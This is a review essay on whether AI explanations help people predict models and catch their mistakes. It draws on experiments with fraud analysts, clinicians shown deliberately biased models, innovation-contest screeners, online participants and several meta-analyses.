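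People recruited online, who had to pass an exam before taking part, read a question, the model's answer and its explanation, then inferred how the model would answer a related question. On questions with two possible answers, about 80% of these predictions were correct for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When the researchers made a model justify an answer it had not chosen, the share of correct predictions fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, which shows that the test could detect bad explanations. How plausible people found an explanation was unrelated to how well it helped them predict the model's answers, so training a model to write explanations that people approve of may not make it more predictable.

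But Chen and colleagues had no group that predicted without explanations. GPT-4 often answers correctly, so participants might have scored well by ignoring the explanation and giving the correct answer. Participants could also set aside related questions that the explanation didn't settle, which left about 59% of the related general-knowledge questions counting toward the score. Hase and Bansal's design avoids both problems.

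Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, restored the missing comparison by having people and language models predict a model's answers to altered questions, first from its original answer alone and then with its explanation as well. Both predicted more accurately with explanations. The people worked with 50 of GPT-4's answers and seven altered questions for each. Some alterations changed a single word, as in "Do all birds fly?" to "Do some birds fly?" or the substitution of a synonym, and others added background facts.

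Explanations raised the score of a weaker language model serving as predictor by about 30 percentage points and that of a stronger one by about 15. The stronger model could already predict many of the answers without explanations. The models could decline to answer, so some of the gain may have come from guessing more often. On one set of yes-or-no questions, the weaker model was right only 40.5% of the time without explanations, below the 50% expected from random guessing. The kind of alteration that produced the largest gain also differed between the two models, so the measured value of an explanation depends partly on the predictor and on how the researchers wrote the questions.

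The same two researchers published a comparison of several kinds of explanation in June 2026. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), no people did any predicting. GPT-5-mini predicted how three smaller language models would answer questions about short passages, first without and then with an explanation of the answer to another question on the same passage. One family of explanations consisted of feature attributions for parts of the passage. The researchers put these into words with fixed templates or had another language model rewrite them more fluently. The other family consisted of rationales that the answering model wrote itself, either before its answer (a chain of thought) or afterwards as a justification. Averaged over the three models, the gains in exactly correct predictions were:

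| Explanation | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought, written before the answer | +21.5 |
| Most influential sentence | +13.8 |
| Most influential sentence and words | +8.6 |
| Justification, written after the answer | +3.5 |
| Attribution rewritten by a language model | +2.1 |
| Most influential words | −0.3 |

A plain template containing the right sentence did far better than a polished rewrite or a justification, so fluency evidently mattered little. Single words had almost no effect, presumably because they lacked context.

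When the researchers gave GPT-5-mini one model's chain of thought and asked it to predict a different model, most of the gain remained. Llama's reasoning, for example, added 24.0 points for predicting Llama and 18.2 on average for predicting the others, so about three quarters of the benefit came from information about the passage that helps to predict any competent model. In one case, a model noted in its reasoning that the passage mentioned an office of Western medicine but no office of Eastern medicine. That helped GPT-5-mini predict that the model would decline to say when the Eastern office was founded, and it would have helped anyone answer the question correctly. The researchers chose the questions at random and did not balance them by whether the models were right, so knowing the correct answer was again a good way to predict the output.

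Help finding the correct answer may be more valuable to a supervisor than insight into the model. It is unclear whether people would get as much help from the same text as a language model does. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people about what followed from an explanation roughly as often as people agreed with one another. However, people did not agree with one another especially closely, and the task was narrower than predicting an answer from a long chain of reasoning. Hong and Roth leave open how well a language model's predictions match people's.

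### Knowing the model and knowing the truth

An output is wrong if it differs from the truth. Being able to predict the output tells a person only what the output will be, and someone reviewing it can already see that.

Being able to predict a model is neither sufficient nor necessary for catching its errors. A fraud analyst who can work out any transaction's score exactly, but has no idea which purchases are honest, has no grounds for rejecting wrong scores more often than right ones, so her sensitivity (d') is zero. A colleague who doesn't know how the model works can still overrule a high score if the cardholder has just confirmed the purchase to him.

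Most reviewers are somewhere in between, and understanding the model could still help them. An analyst may know that a mismatch between addresses raises the score, and also that many people send presents in December. She needs both facts to realize that she should be wary of high scores in December. A defender of simulation tests can reasonably argue that this is how understanding a model is supposed to help. Experiments are needed to find out whether people do combine the two kinds of knowledge during a review.

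### Predicting an AI and deciding with it

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested the same explanations in a prediction task and a decision task. Participants saw 24 photos of meals, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on each plate. The AI was right 75% of the time. Its explanations were either four photos of meals it had treated as similar or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised.

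In the prediction task, 183 people saw the actual amount of fat on the plate and predicted what the AI would decide. They were right 64% of the time with either kind of explanation. From these results alone, a researcher would conclude that either kind would do, or perhaps choose the photos because 62% of participants preferred them.

In the decision task, 102 other people judged the meals themselves. Some worked without AI, some saw only its answer, and 65 saw its answer with explanations. When the AI was right, people did about equally well with photos (78%) and ingredients (81%). When it was wrong, they gave the correct answer 63% of the time with photos but only 48% with ingredients. The prediction task had not shown this difference. People's preferences also reversed, with 63% now preferring the ingredient lists, even though these were worse for catching errors. Buçinca and colleagues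 repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

Because each question had only two answers, we can use these averages as hit and false-alarm rates. They give a d' of about 1.1 and a threshold of about 0.2 with photos, compared with about 0.8 and 0.5 with ingredients. The photos seem to have made people both better at telling right answers from wrong ones and more willing to reject answers, although estimates from group averages are rough. One of the AI's mistakes suggests how photos could help. It mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and anyone who recognised the churros could see the confusion by comparing them with the four meals it showed as "similar".

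Buçinca and colleagues think the tasks gave different results because people have to study an AI's explanation to predict the AI, but can make a decision without reading it. In a small follow-up that fits this account, eleven people did the decision task while thinking aloud, which probably made them pay more attention to the explanations. Eight of them preferred the photos, as people had in the prediction task. Supervisors with many outputs to check can also skip explanations, so a test that forces people to read them may overstate the explanations' effect at work. Even the decision task was only a ten-minute online job, with much less at stake than in the experiments with fraud analysts.

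### When better predictors correct less

Buçinca and colleagues had some people predict the model and others make decisions, but *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) measured both in the same people. In the first experiment, 1,250 online workers estimated the sale prices of New York apartments, most of them with help from a model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. The model used either two of these facts or all eight, and only some participants could see its weights. For each apartment, participants with a model guessed what price it would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate.

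People who saw the weights of the two-feature model predicted their model's prices best, which isn't surprising, since it added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. On ordinary apartments, though, they followed its prices no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model with hidden weights followed theirs. They would have done better to follow it, because the model was more accurate than they were.

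The researchers then showed participants an apartment designed to make the model fail, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it $700,000 higher than it would have priced the same apartment with one bathroom. People who could see the weights gave estimates closer to this inflated price than people who couldn't (p = 0.003). A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, gave the same result. Nobody sold this apartment, so it has no true price, and "correcting" the model here means moving away from its estimate. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who had the model estimated the price less accurately than people who had no model.

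With visible weights, people found the two-feature model the easiest to predict and the eight-feature model the hardest, but the number of features had no strong effect on how well they corrected the model's mistakes. Visible weights seem to have made correction worse whether they made prediction easier or harder.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues proposed two reasons. People with a lot of numbers to read might not notice that an apartment is odd. They might also stick to the price they had just predicted the model would give, which was too high if they had predicted it well. People who couldn't see the weights tended to guess too low a price for the model, apparently because they assumed it would adjust for the strange layout. That assumption was wrong, but their guess was closer to a sensible price.

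Two more experiments tested these ideas. In one, 1,000 people priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model, and showing them the model's weights no longer made a significant difference to how much they corrected its errors. In the other, 800 people were not asked to guess the model's price. Those who saw the weights again corrected less, so sticking to one's own guess about the model can't be the whole reason. Some participants also saw a message in red that pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms but gave no information about the model. They moved further from the model's price, and the difference between visible and hidden weights was no longer statistically significant.

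These experiments are large and their main result appeared more than once, but they cover one kind of decision and only a few unusual apartments. They also varied how the model was displayed rather than how well people could predict it, so a display that made the model just as predictable with less to read might not do the same harm. Still, the experiments are good evidence against assuming that an explanation that helps people predict a model will also help them correct it.

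### When prediction is the right target

Some people have to act before there is an output to review. A developer deciding where a model may be used, for example, needs to foresee where it will fail. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues foresaw a failure when they designed the apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. They could see the model's weight on bathrooms, knew that a third bathroom adds little to a one-bedroom home, and concluded that the model would overprice the apartment. Their participants could see the same weight but had little time and no reason to look for failures. Model internals may therefore be more useful to people searching for bad cases, including those who audit a whole model, than to people working through ordinary ones.

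Prediction also matters to people who want to change or reproduce an output. A loan applicant rejected by a bank's model wants to know what would get the loan approved next time, which is a counterfactual question. Field workers may have to apply a simple decision rule in their heads. Arora and colleagues' editing task is closer than guessing labels to the work of a tester who wants to find out how easily someone could fool a model.

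People often generalise from one of a language model's answers to the next, so someone who reads a convincing explanation may stop checking similar answers. If her expectations are only as accurate as those of Chen and colleagues' participants, about one in five of those expectations will be wrong. An engineer who decides which jobs to give an agent is also making a prediction. She needs to know which jobs the agent will get wrong, but not what code it will write.

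A study could test that directly by showing participants examples of an agent's past work, with or without explanations, and asking which of a set of new jobs it will fail at. The researchers would then run the agent on those jobs and compute the participants' hit and false-alarm rates. The study should probably not copy Hase and Bansal's even split between right and wrong outputs. That split is useful for testing whether people understand a model, but an engineer planning an agent's work also needs a realistic idea of how often it fails.

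## What happens when professionals use explanations in their own work?

Fraud analysts know roughly how common fraud is because they look for it every day. Researchers who test explanations on analysts can keep fraud at its usual rate or change it, and the choice matters. Two experiments at the same online merchant, with the same three analysts, used different fraud rates, among other differences, and reached different conclusions. Jesus and colleagues concluded that explanations recovered some of the accuracy that analysts lost when they saw the model's score. Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the work under more realistic conditions and found no evidence that explanations helped.

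### When half the purchases are fraudulent

Jesus and colleagues took 1,300 past transactions from the range of scores that analysts review. They chose them so that half were fraudulent, compared with about 15% of all transactions in that range. The analysts could approve or decline each transaction, but not escalate it. They reviewed the first 200 with no information from the model, the next 200 with the model's score, and the last 900 with both the score and an explanation. Of the explanations, 300 came from LIME, 300 from SHAP, and 300 from TreeInterpreter, a similar tool for models built from decision trees.

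| Analysts see | Accuracy | Frauds declined | Honest purchases declined | Seconds per decision | Accuracy if 15% were fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 | 77.0% |
| + score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 | 72.1% |
| + score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 | 80.5% |
| + score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 | 78.1% |
| + score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 | 79.5% |

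With the score on the screen, the analysts worked faster, but their accuracy fell to little better than a coin toss. It rose again when explanations appeared. The fall was statistically significant at the 10% level the researchers used (p = 0.08), but the rise was not. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the rise as significant, which doesn't match what Jesus and colleagues report.

I would be wary of the rise for another reason, which is how low it starts.

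When the three analysts had the score alone, their decisions on the transactions they all reviewed agreed about as often as they would by chance, so almost any later group would have looked better by comparison.

The last column of the table shows the analysts' calculated accuracy at the real fraud rate, assuming they declined the same shares of frauds and honest purchases. For analysts who saw only the transaction, that is 0.15 × 35.9% + 0.85 × 84.3%, or 77.0%. One of the main findings was that, at the artificial rate, analysts did best with no help from the model. At the real rate, all three groups with explanations would have been more accurate than the group with no help, because they declined fewer honest purchases and most purchases are honest.

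The artificial fraud rate may also have affected the analysts' decisions. When they saw only the transaction, they declined about a quarter of purchases when half were fraudulent. They declined 22% in the second experiment, where 15% were fraudulent. They seem to have relied on their usual sense of how common fraud is, which didn't fit the sample.

### Counting mistakes in dollars

Accuracy also treats a $20 purchase like a $2,000 one, and a missed fraud like an offended customer. Amarasinghe and colleagues replaced it with percent dollar regret, the share of possible revenue that the merchant loses through wrong decisions:

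regret = money lost through wrong decisions / money earned if every decision were right

In symbols, where V is the total dollar value of the purchases named in brackets:

regret = [α × V(frauds approved) + (β + δλ) × V(honest purchases declined)] / [(1 + λ) × V(all honest purchases)]

The researchers chose the four constants from past data and conversations with the analysts:

- α is the cost of approving a fraud, as a multiple of its value. They set it to 3, because the merchant loses the goods, pays a surcharge and may attract more fraud.
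- β is the chance that a customer whose purchase is declined doesn't complete it some other way, such as with another card. They had no data on this and set it to 0.5.
- λ is the customer's future business, as a multiple of today's purchase. They set it to 3.
- δ is the chance that a declined customer never comes back, which they set to 0.1.

An honest purchase is therefore worth 1 + 3 = 4 times its price to the merchant, and declining it by mistake costs 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times its price. A missed fraud costs 3.75 times as much as a wrongly declined purchase at the same price.

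Suppose an analyst reviews honest purchases of $50, $100 and $250 and a fraudulent one of $200. Perfect decisions would earn the merchant 4 × $400 = $1,600. If she approves all four, she loses 3 × $200 = $600, and the regret is 37.5%. If she declines the fraud and the $100 purchase, she loses 0.8 × $100 = $80, and the regret is 5%. Her accuracy is 75% in both cases, because she makes one mistake in four.

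Escalated transactions count as correct decisions, on the assumption that the senior analyst gets them right, but each adds ten minutes to the decision time.

### The same task at the real fraud rate

The second experiment had seven conditions with 500 transactions each. Two of them used the placebo lists, one of random features and the other of irrelevant facts.

| Analysts see | Regret | Seconds | Accuracy | Frauds declined | Honest purchases declined | Escalated |
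|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction only | 9.5% | 79.2 | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% |
| + score | 8.9% | 51.3 | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% |
| + score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% |
| + score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% |
| + score and LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% |
| + score and random features | 9.0% | 56.3 | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% |
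| + score and irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 62.2 | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% |

This time the score helped, with accuracy rising by almost six points (p = 0.03) and decisions taking 28 seconds less. About 22 of those seconds came from fewer escalations, at ten minutes each. Regret barely changed because the analysts declined fewer honest purchases but missed as many frauds as before, and missed frauds are the more expensive mistake.

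None of the real explanations significantly changed regret or accuracy compared with the score alone, but they added time. The delay was statistically significant for TreeSHAP (p = 0.01) and TreeInterpreter (p = 0.03), and ranged across all three tools from two to four and a half extra hours per thousand transactions.

The LIME arm had the highest accuracy and also the highest regret. Its analysts declined about the same share of frauds as those with TreeSHAP but declined fewer honest purchases, so their higher regret probably reflects the size of the purchases they got wrong. A few expensive frauds can change regret a lot, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Accuracy is no better a guide here, since an analyst who approved everything would score 85%, more than any arm. That analyst's regret would be about 13% if frauds and honest purchases were of similar size.

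The real explanations brought no benefit to compare with the placebos, but the placebo results still help show side effects. Analysts declined fewer purchases, including fraudulent ones, with nearly every kind of explanation than with the score alone. If a declined fraud counts as a hit, the threshold for declining, c, rises from 0.60 with the score alone to between 0.71 and 0.85 with real explanations, and to 0.78 and 0.92 with the two placebos. Sensitivity doesn't rise in any of these arms. Any extra box on the screen may make analysts more willing to approve purchases, or they may have become more willing as the experiment went on. These estimates are rough because each arm had only about 75 frauds.

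The analysts still felt more confident with explanations. They gave the top confidence rating to 24% of their decisions with the score alone, 27% with TreeSHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. They rated the information they got with placebo explanations as worse than what they got with no explanation, even though both included the transaction and the score. But they made much the same decisions with placebos as with real explanations, and escalated no more often.

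### How much the fraud experiments can settle

The two experiments' results on explanations differ less than their conclusions suggest. In both, explanations brought no statistically significant gain in accuracy over the score alone. The results differ more on the score itself, which was associated with worse decisions in the first experiment and better ones in the second. Amarasinghe and colleagues changed the fraud rate, the measure, the available actions and the sample size at once, so nobody can say for certain which change was responsible for the difference.

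The ranking of the tools also changed between experiments. LIME was the slowest of the three in the first experiment, and the analysts rated it worst for helping them decide faster. In the second experiment, it was the fastest and gave them the most confidence.

Both teams ran the stages in order, so the effect of each new piece of information is mixed with the effect of practice. Practice may explain some of the improvement with the score. The order makes the result for explanations a little more convincing, because they came later, when practice should have helped, and still showed no gain. But it also makes the explanations harder to compare with each other. TreeSHAP came first and the placebos last, and Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the analysts had learned to ignore explanations by the time they saw the placebos.

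The choice of constants is less of a worry, because the researchers recalculated regret for many combinations, with a missed fraud costing from one to six times its value, and found no significant difference between arms in any of them. This only shows that the result doesn't depend on how much each mistake is assumed to cost. A study with more analysts or more frauds could still find a modest benefit or harm.

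In interviews afterwards, the analysts described different habits. One said they had stopped using explanations that didn't make sense and had got faster. Another read the explanations carefully and double-checked them. The analysts wanted to know how accurate the explanations had been on earlier transactions and whether the highlighted features matched how their team usually decided. They also wanted to see the important information in one window, without scrolling. The lists provided none of this. Amarasinghe and colleagues think the model may have picked up the same signals as the analysts, in which case listing them would have told the analysts little new.

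All three tools date from the 2010s and produce feature attributions, so the experiments provide little evidence about other types of explanation, such as similar examples, counterfactuals or written reasons. They also cover only transactions on which the model was unsure. Neither experiment directly measured whether explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes, because a score of 560 isn't a verdict that can be right or wrong.

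### Written reasons in an innovation contest

MIT Solve, a platform that funds social enterprises, has to screen many proposals before its judges can look closely at any of them. In Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*,

Seventy-two experts and 156 community screeners decided which of 48 real submissions to a health equity challenge met the minimum standard for the next round. The experts were the platform's employees, sponsors and reviewers. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to two of three conditions: no AI help, GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the submission, or that recommendation with GPT-4's written reasons for it.

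Screeners with AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal. When GPT-4 recommended failing one on objective grounds, meaning facts that a screener could check, the written reasons made no significant difference to whether screeners followed the recommendation. On subjective grounds, where screeners had less to check the reasons against, they followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if it came with reasons. Experts were as susceptible as other screeners.

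A later paper on the experiment, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), reports that both groups with AI advice outperformed people screening alone across 3,002 decisions. Adding the AI's reasons made screeners follow its advice more often but did not improve their screening. The result resembles a change in threshold rather than sensitivity. There were also signs that the reasons led screeners to reject more unconventional proposals with high potential, which is a serious mistake at this stage because nobody looks at a rejected proposal again.

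*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), a trade press article about research with 228 evaluators of innovation proposals, reports that AI advice with explanations may lead to worse decisions than advice alone. The conference paper supports a more cautious conclusion, that the explanations did not improve quality and may have done harm in one respect.

Lane and colleagues also tracked screeners' mouse clicks. When the AI recommended failing a proposal on objective grounds, screeners who clicked more on the recommendation overrode it more often, especially if it came with written reasons. Closer reading may have protected them from bad advice, but the researchers allow that screeners who already disagreed may have clicked more because they were looking for grounds to overrule the AI.

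### Doctors and a deliberately biased model

In a randomised study published in the medical journal *JAMA*, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan showed professionals a bad model to find out whether explanations helped them notice that it was bad. According to The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states took part online. They read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, with test results and chest X-rays, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

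Two of the nine cases came without AI help, to measure the clinicians' accuracy on their own. Six came with a model's predictions, and one came with advice from an imaginary colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see the predictions with heat maps of the parts of the X-ray the model had relied on, and 231 to see the predictions only.

Some of the predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat map highlighted low bone density, which is a sign of age but irrelevant to pneumonia. Jabbour and colleagues expected clinicians to see that the model was relying on irrelevant information and to disregard its prediction.

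By themselves, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| | Predictions only | Predictions and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps made up for only about 2 of the 11 points that clinicians lost because of the biased models, and that difference was not statistically significant. Without heat maps, the loss came mostly from lower specificity, meaning clinicians more often diagnosed conditions that patients didn't have.

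A biased prediction did far more harm than a standard one did good. If the overall effect is the average across patients, clinicians without heat maps would be better off with no AI once about one prediction in five was biased. With heat maps, the figure would be about one in three, but this depends on gains from the heat maps that may be due to chance.

This is the most direct evidence so far that professionals can see a sign of bad reasoning and still follow the advice. But the study may understate what heat maps can do for people who know how to read them. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that a clinician has to understand what an explanation is communicating as well as the explanation itself, and the participants were mostly trained to treat patients rather than to interpret a model. They also answered a web survey, with no patient present and no colleague nearby.

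### Other trials in medicine

Neurosurgeons also gained little from heat maps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans alone, then with an AI's prediction, then with a heat map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction, and to 88.5% with the heat map. Only the first gain was statistically significant. The heat map always came last, so the extra 0.8 points might have come from another look at the scan.

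Only eight of the studies in that review (15.7%) had a low risk of bias, and these don't all measure the same thing. One surveyed 97 clinicians, who rated a common kind of heat map highly for trust and understanding, but the study didn't test their decisions. Another compared three kinds of explanation in 118 people and found that counterfactuals did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction, but the participants weren't medical experts.

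Explanations did improve accuracy in at least one medical study. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports the gain from a survey in which a mock-up algorithm gave diagnostic advice about sore throats. All of the advice was correct, and when an AI is never wrong, anything that makes people trust it more, even a confident tone of voice, will make them more accurate. The result is useful to a clinic whose staff ignore good advice, but the study could not show whether the explanations help people reject bad advice.

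Medical researchers have also begun to use controls like the ones in the fraud experiment. For *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers shuffled and recombined the features and contributions that made up the explanations of a suggested insulin dose. Experts checked that the results didn't describe a rare but plausible patient. Clinicians, who didn't know the explanation was faulty, chose a dose alone, then with the AI's suggestion, then with the explanation. This is a harder test than a list of irrelevant facts, because the faulty explanation contains the right kinds of information but the details are wrong. The researchers tried it on only ten cases.

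In the experiment reported in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, intensive care doctors chose doses of fluid and of vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. For some decisions they saw an AI's recommendation, for others a recommendation with an explanation, and for others information from human peers. The peer condition helps separate the AI's influence from that of any second opinion, since a doctor might move her dose just as far towards a colleague's suggestion.

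### What realism buys and what it costs

The merchant can act directly on Amarasinghe and colleagues' fraud-detection results. On this evidence, it should keep showing analysts the score and has no reason to slow them down with these explanations. A study of online workers could not have supported that advice, because those workers don't know what an honest purchase looks like on this site and can't call a senior analyst. Simplified tasks can also mislead researchers about which explanation is better, as Buçinca and colleagues found in their study using photos of meals.

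This realism limited the sample to three people. They were all the analysts available for the work, so a larger budget would not have added more. Jabbour and colleagues had 457 clinicians, but only by moving the work from the hospital to a web survey. Even the merchant's experiment was not fully realistic. One analyst found it much less stressful than the job because there were fewer transactions to review in the time. The analysts also didn't get the feedback on their decisions that they get at work, which might have helped them learn to use the explanations better.

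It is also harder to tell who was right in real work. Amarasinghe and colleagues had to assume that senior analysts never make mistakes. The problem is worse in the innovation contest, where experienced judges disagree about what makes a proposal promising. Lane and colleagues note that the quality of a creative idea can be hard to establish even after someone has carried it out.

Results from one workplace may not hold in another, or even in the same one a few months later. The fraud analysts said managers often change their priorities. An analyst may specialise in expensive purchases or in one region, and the pressure to decide quickly differs on Black Friday. A merchant that loses more customers when it declines their cards would need a different δ and might prefer a different display.

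A realistic rate of AI errors may be the hardest part of supervision to reproduce in a study. At 15% fraud, 500 transactions contain about 75 frauds, which was barely enough to estimate how many the analysts caught. If an AI is wrong once in a hundred outputs, a reviewer must check 7,500 outputs to see 75 errors. At 51 seconds each, that takes over 100 hours for a single arm. Researchers can save most of those hours by planting extra errors, but reviewers may then come to expect more errors than they would at work. Or they may keep their usual expectations and miss more errors, as the analysts seem to have done when half the purchases were fraudulent.

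## When do explanations help people reject wrong advice?

Across many experiments, explanations have on average made almost no difference to how well people do with AI advice. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured how well people and AI did separately and together. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either alone, was therefore not the usual result.

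With explanations, the shortfall was 0.25 standard deviations, and without them it was 0.21. The difference was not statistically significant. (The p-values next to these two figures don't match their confidence intervals, but the intervals overlap almost completely.)

This analysis covers 370 effect sizes from 74 papers, and 142 of those effect sizes involved explanations. Each effect size is one comparison, so an experiment with several groups or measures contributes more than one. Later papers sometimes mistakenly give 370 as the number of studies.

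Vaccaro and colleagues may be premature in suggesting that researchers pay less attention to explanations and more to who does which part of the task. Their analysis measured overall performance, which can stay the same if people accept more right answers and also more wrong ones. It also grouped attributions, heat maps and written reasons together, so some kinds of explanation could help while others do harm. Results varied a great deal between experiments, and sampling error accounted for only about 2% of the variation.

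A newer analysis by the same researchers covers only generative AI, such as chatbots. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (by 0.35). This time, gains over people alone were larger in experiments with explanations (p = 0.002). But such gains can also come from following a good AI more often, rather than from rejecting its wrong advice. The paper reports no such link with explanations for the comparison with the better of the two, though that comparison rests on much less evidence because only 54 of the 451 experiments measured the AI alone. The researchers call the result on explanations exploratory, and they did not correct for the number of factors they tested. AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted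 the data, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage.

Neither average can tell a designer which explanations would help people reject wrong answers. Other researchers have proposed conditions under which they should.

### When checking costs less than doing the task

People who accept advice without reading the explanation may be making sensible use of their time. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, describe this as a choice in which people weigh the effort and benefits of working through a task against those of relying on the AI. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance if it makes checking the advice easy enough to be worthwhile.

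Here is a simplified version of that choice. Suppose a participant accepts every answer she doesn't check. Checking pays if

error rate of the AI × share of errors that checking fixes × value of a right answer > cost of checking

If the AI is wrong one time in ten, checking fixes eight in ten of those errors, and each right answer earns 50 cents, then checking an answer is worth 4 cents on average. Someone who values her time at $12 an hour should spend no more than 12 seconds on it. If an explanation takes a minute to read, she will do better to ignore it, however good it is. If the AI is wrong only one time in a hundred, a check is worth just over a second of her time.

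Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people, who solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Overreliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow, and how much money was at stake. On hard mazes, people who saw explanations accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's answer. Following a marked path takes much less effort than finding one when the maze is hard, but only slightly less when it is easy.

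This would explain why the coloured lists in the fraud experiments helped so little. An analyst who has read the list still has to investigate the purchase, and two of the three tools made decisions significantly slower. *Don't be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2024) describes a more promising case from programming, where highlights marked the parts of AI-written code that programmers would most likely need to edit. Programmers with the highlights reached solutions faster, perhaps because they knew where to look first.

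### When the explanation lets people verify the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2022), which reviews studies up to 2023, argues that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that the person can use it to verify the answer. In its example, an AI has to decide whether a maze has any route from the entrance to the exit. If the AI answers yes and marks a route, the person can check whether the line crosses a wall, regardless of how the AI found the route. This would explain why a marked path helps when a list of features doesn't. Fok and Weld therefore consider faithfulness, which Moshkovitz and colleagues want from most explanations, less important than verifiability for a single decision.

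Even in a maze, a marked route can confirm the AI's answer but can't refute it, because if the route crosses a wall, another one may still exist. Small changes to the question can also make the same display much less useful. Suppose the maze has three exits and the AI has to choose the nearest. Fok and Weld predict that marking only the route to its chosen exit would not produce complementary performance, because the person would still have to find the other two routes, but that marking the shortest route to each exit would.

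The same applies to highlighted text. If someone asks for a date and the AI highlights a sentence from a trusted source, that sentence may be enough to check the answer. If the AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights "charming", the reader still has to judge the whole review.

Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier studies. By their reading, explanations let people verify the answer in five of them, and only in those five did explanations clearly lead to complementary performance. But they sorted the explanations after the results were known, so the pattern needs testing on new tasks. They also accept that verifiability is a matter of degree. For example, a route with its last tenth missing would still save most of the work. On a decision-theoretic view, an explanation can be worth having even if it only changes how likely a person thinks the answer is to be right.

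Explanations can also reveal an obvious mistake without showing the right answer. If an AI diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, a doctor has reason to doubt the diagnosis. Fok and Weld think this seldom helps, because AI systems often make mistakes for believable reasons. An AI can also be right for a bad reason, in which case a doctor who rejects its diagnosis is wrong. Jabbour and colleagues' trial is another reason to doubt that such explanations help. Clinicians who saw a biased model highlight bone density did not do significantly better than those who saw no heat map.

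Some errors can't be identified in advance. For example, two people may submit identical loan applications, and then one repays while the other defaults. An AI that recommended both loans was wrong about one of them, but no explanation could have helped the lender identify which one. The same problem affects studies of reoffending, which have been popular in this field.

### Logic questions, then and now

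The results are less clear for three of the 29 tasks. Two of these come from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), in which people judged the sentiment of reviews and answered law school logic questions about as accurately as the AI did. People who saw the AI's answers with explanations did better than people alone or the AI alone, but so did people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, as a higher rejection threshold would.

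In their 2026 law school experiment, Cohen and colleagues took the experts' reasons from Bansal and colleagues and the language model's reasons from ChatGPT-5. They also ran a similar experiment with 100 people on visual puzzles. In both experiments, the AI was right on six of ten items. The table shows how often people accepted the AI's right answers and how often they replaced its wrong answers with the correct one.

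| Task | Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic questions | Language model's reasons | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Logic questions | Experts' reasons | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Logic questions | Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Visual puzzles | Language model's reasons | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Visual puzzles | Probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% |

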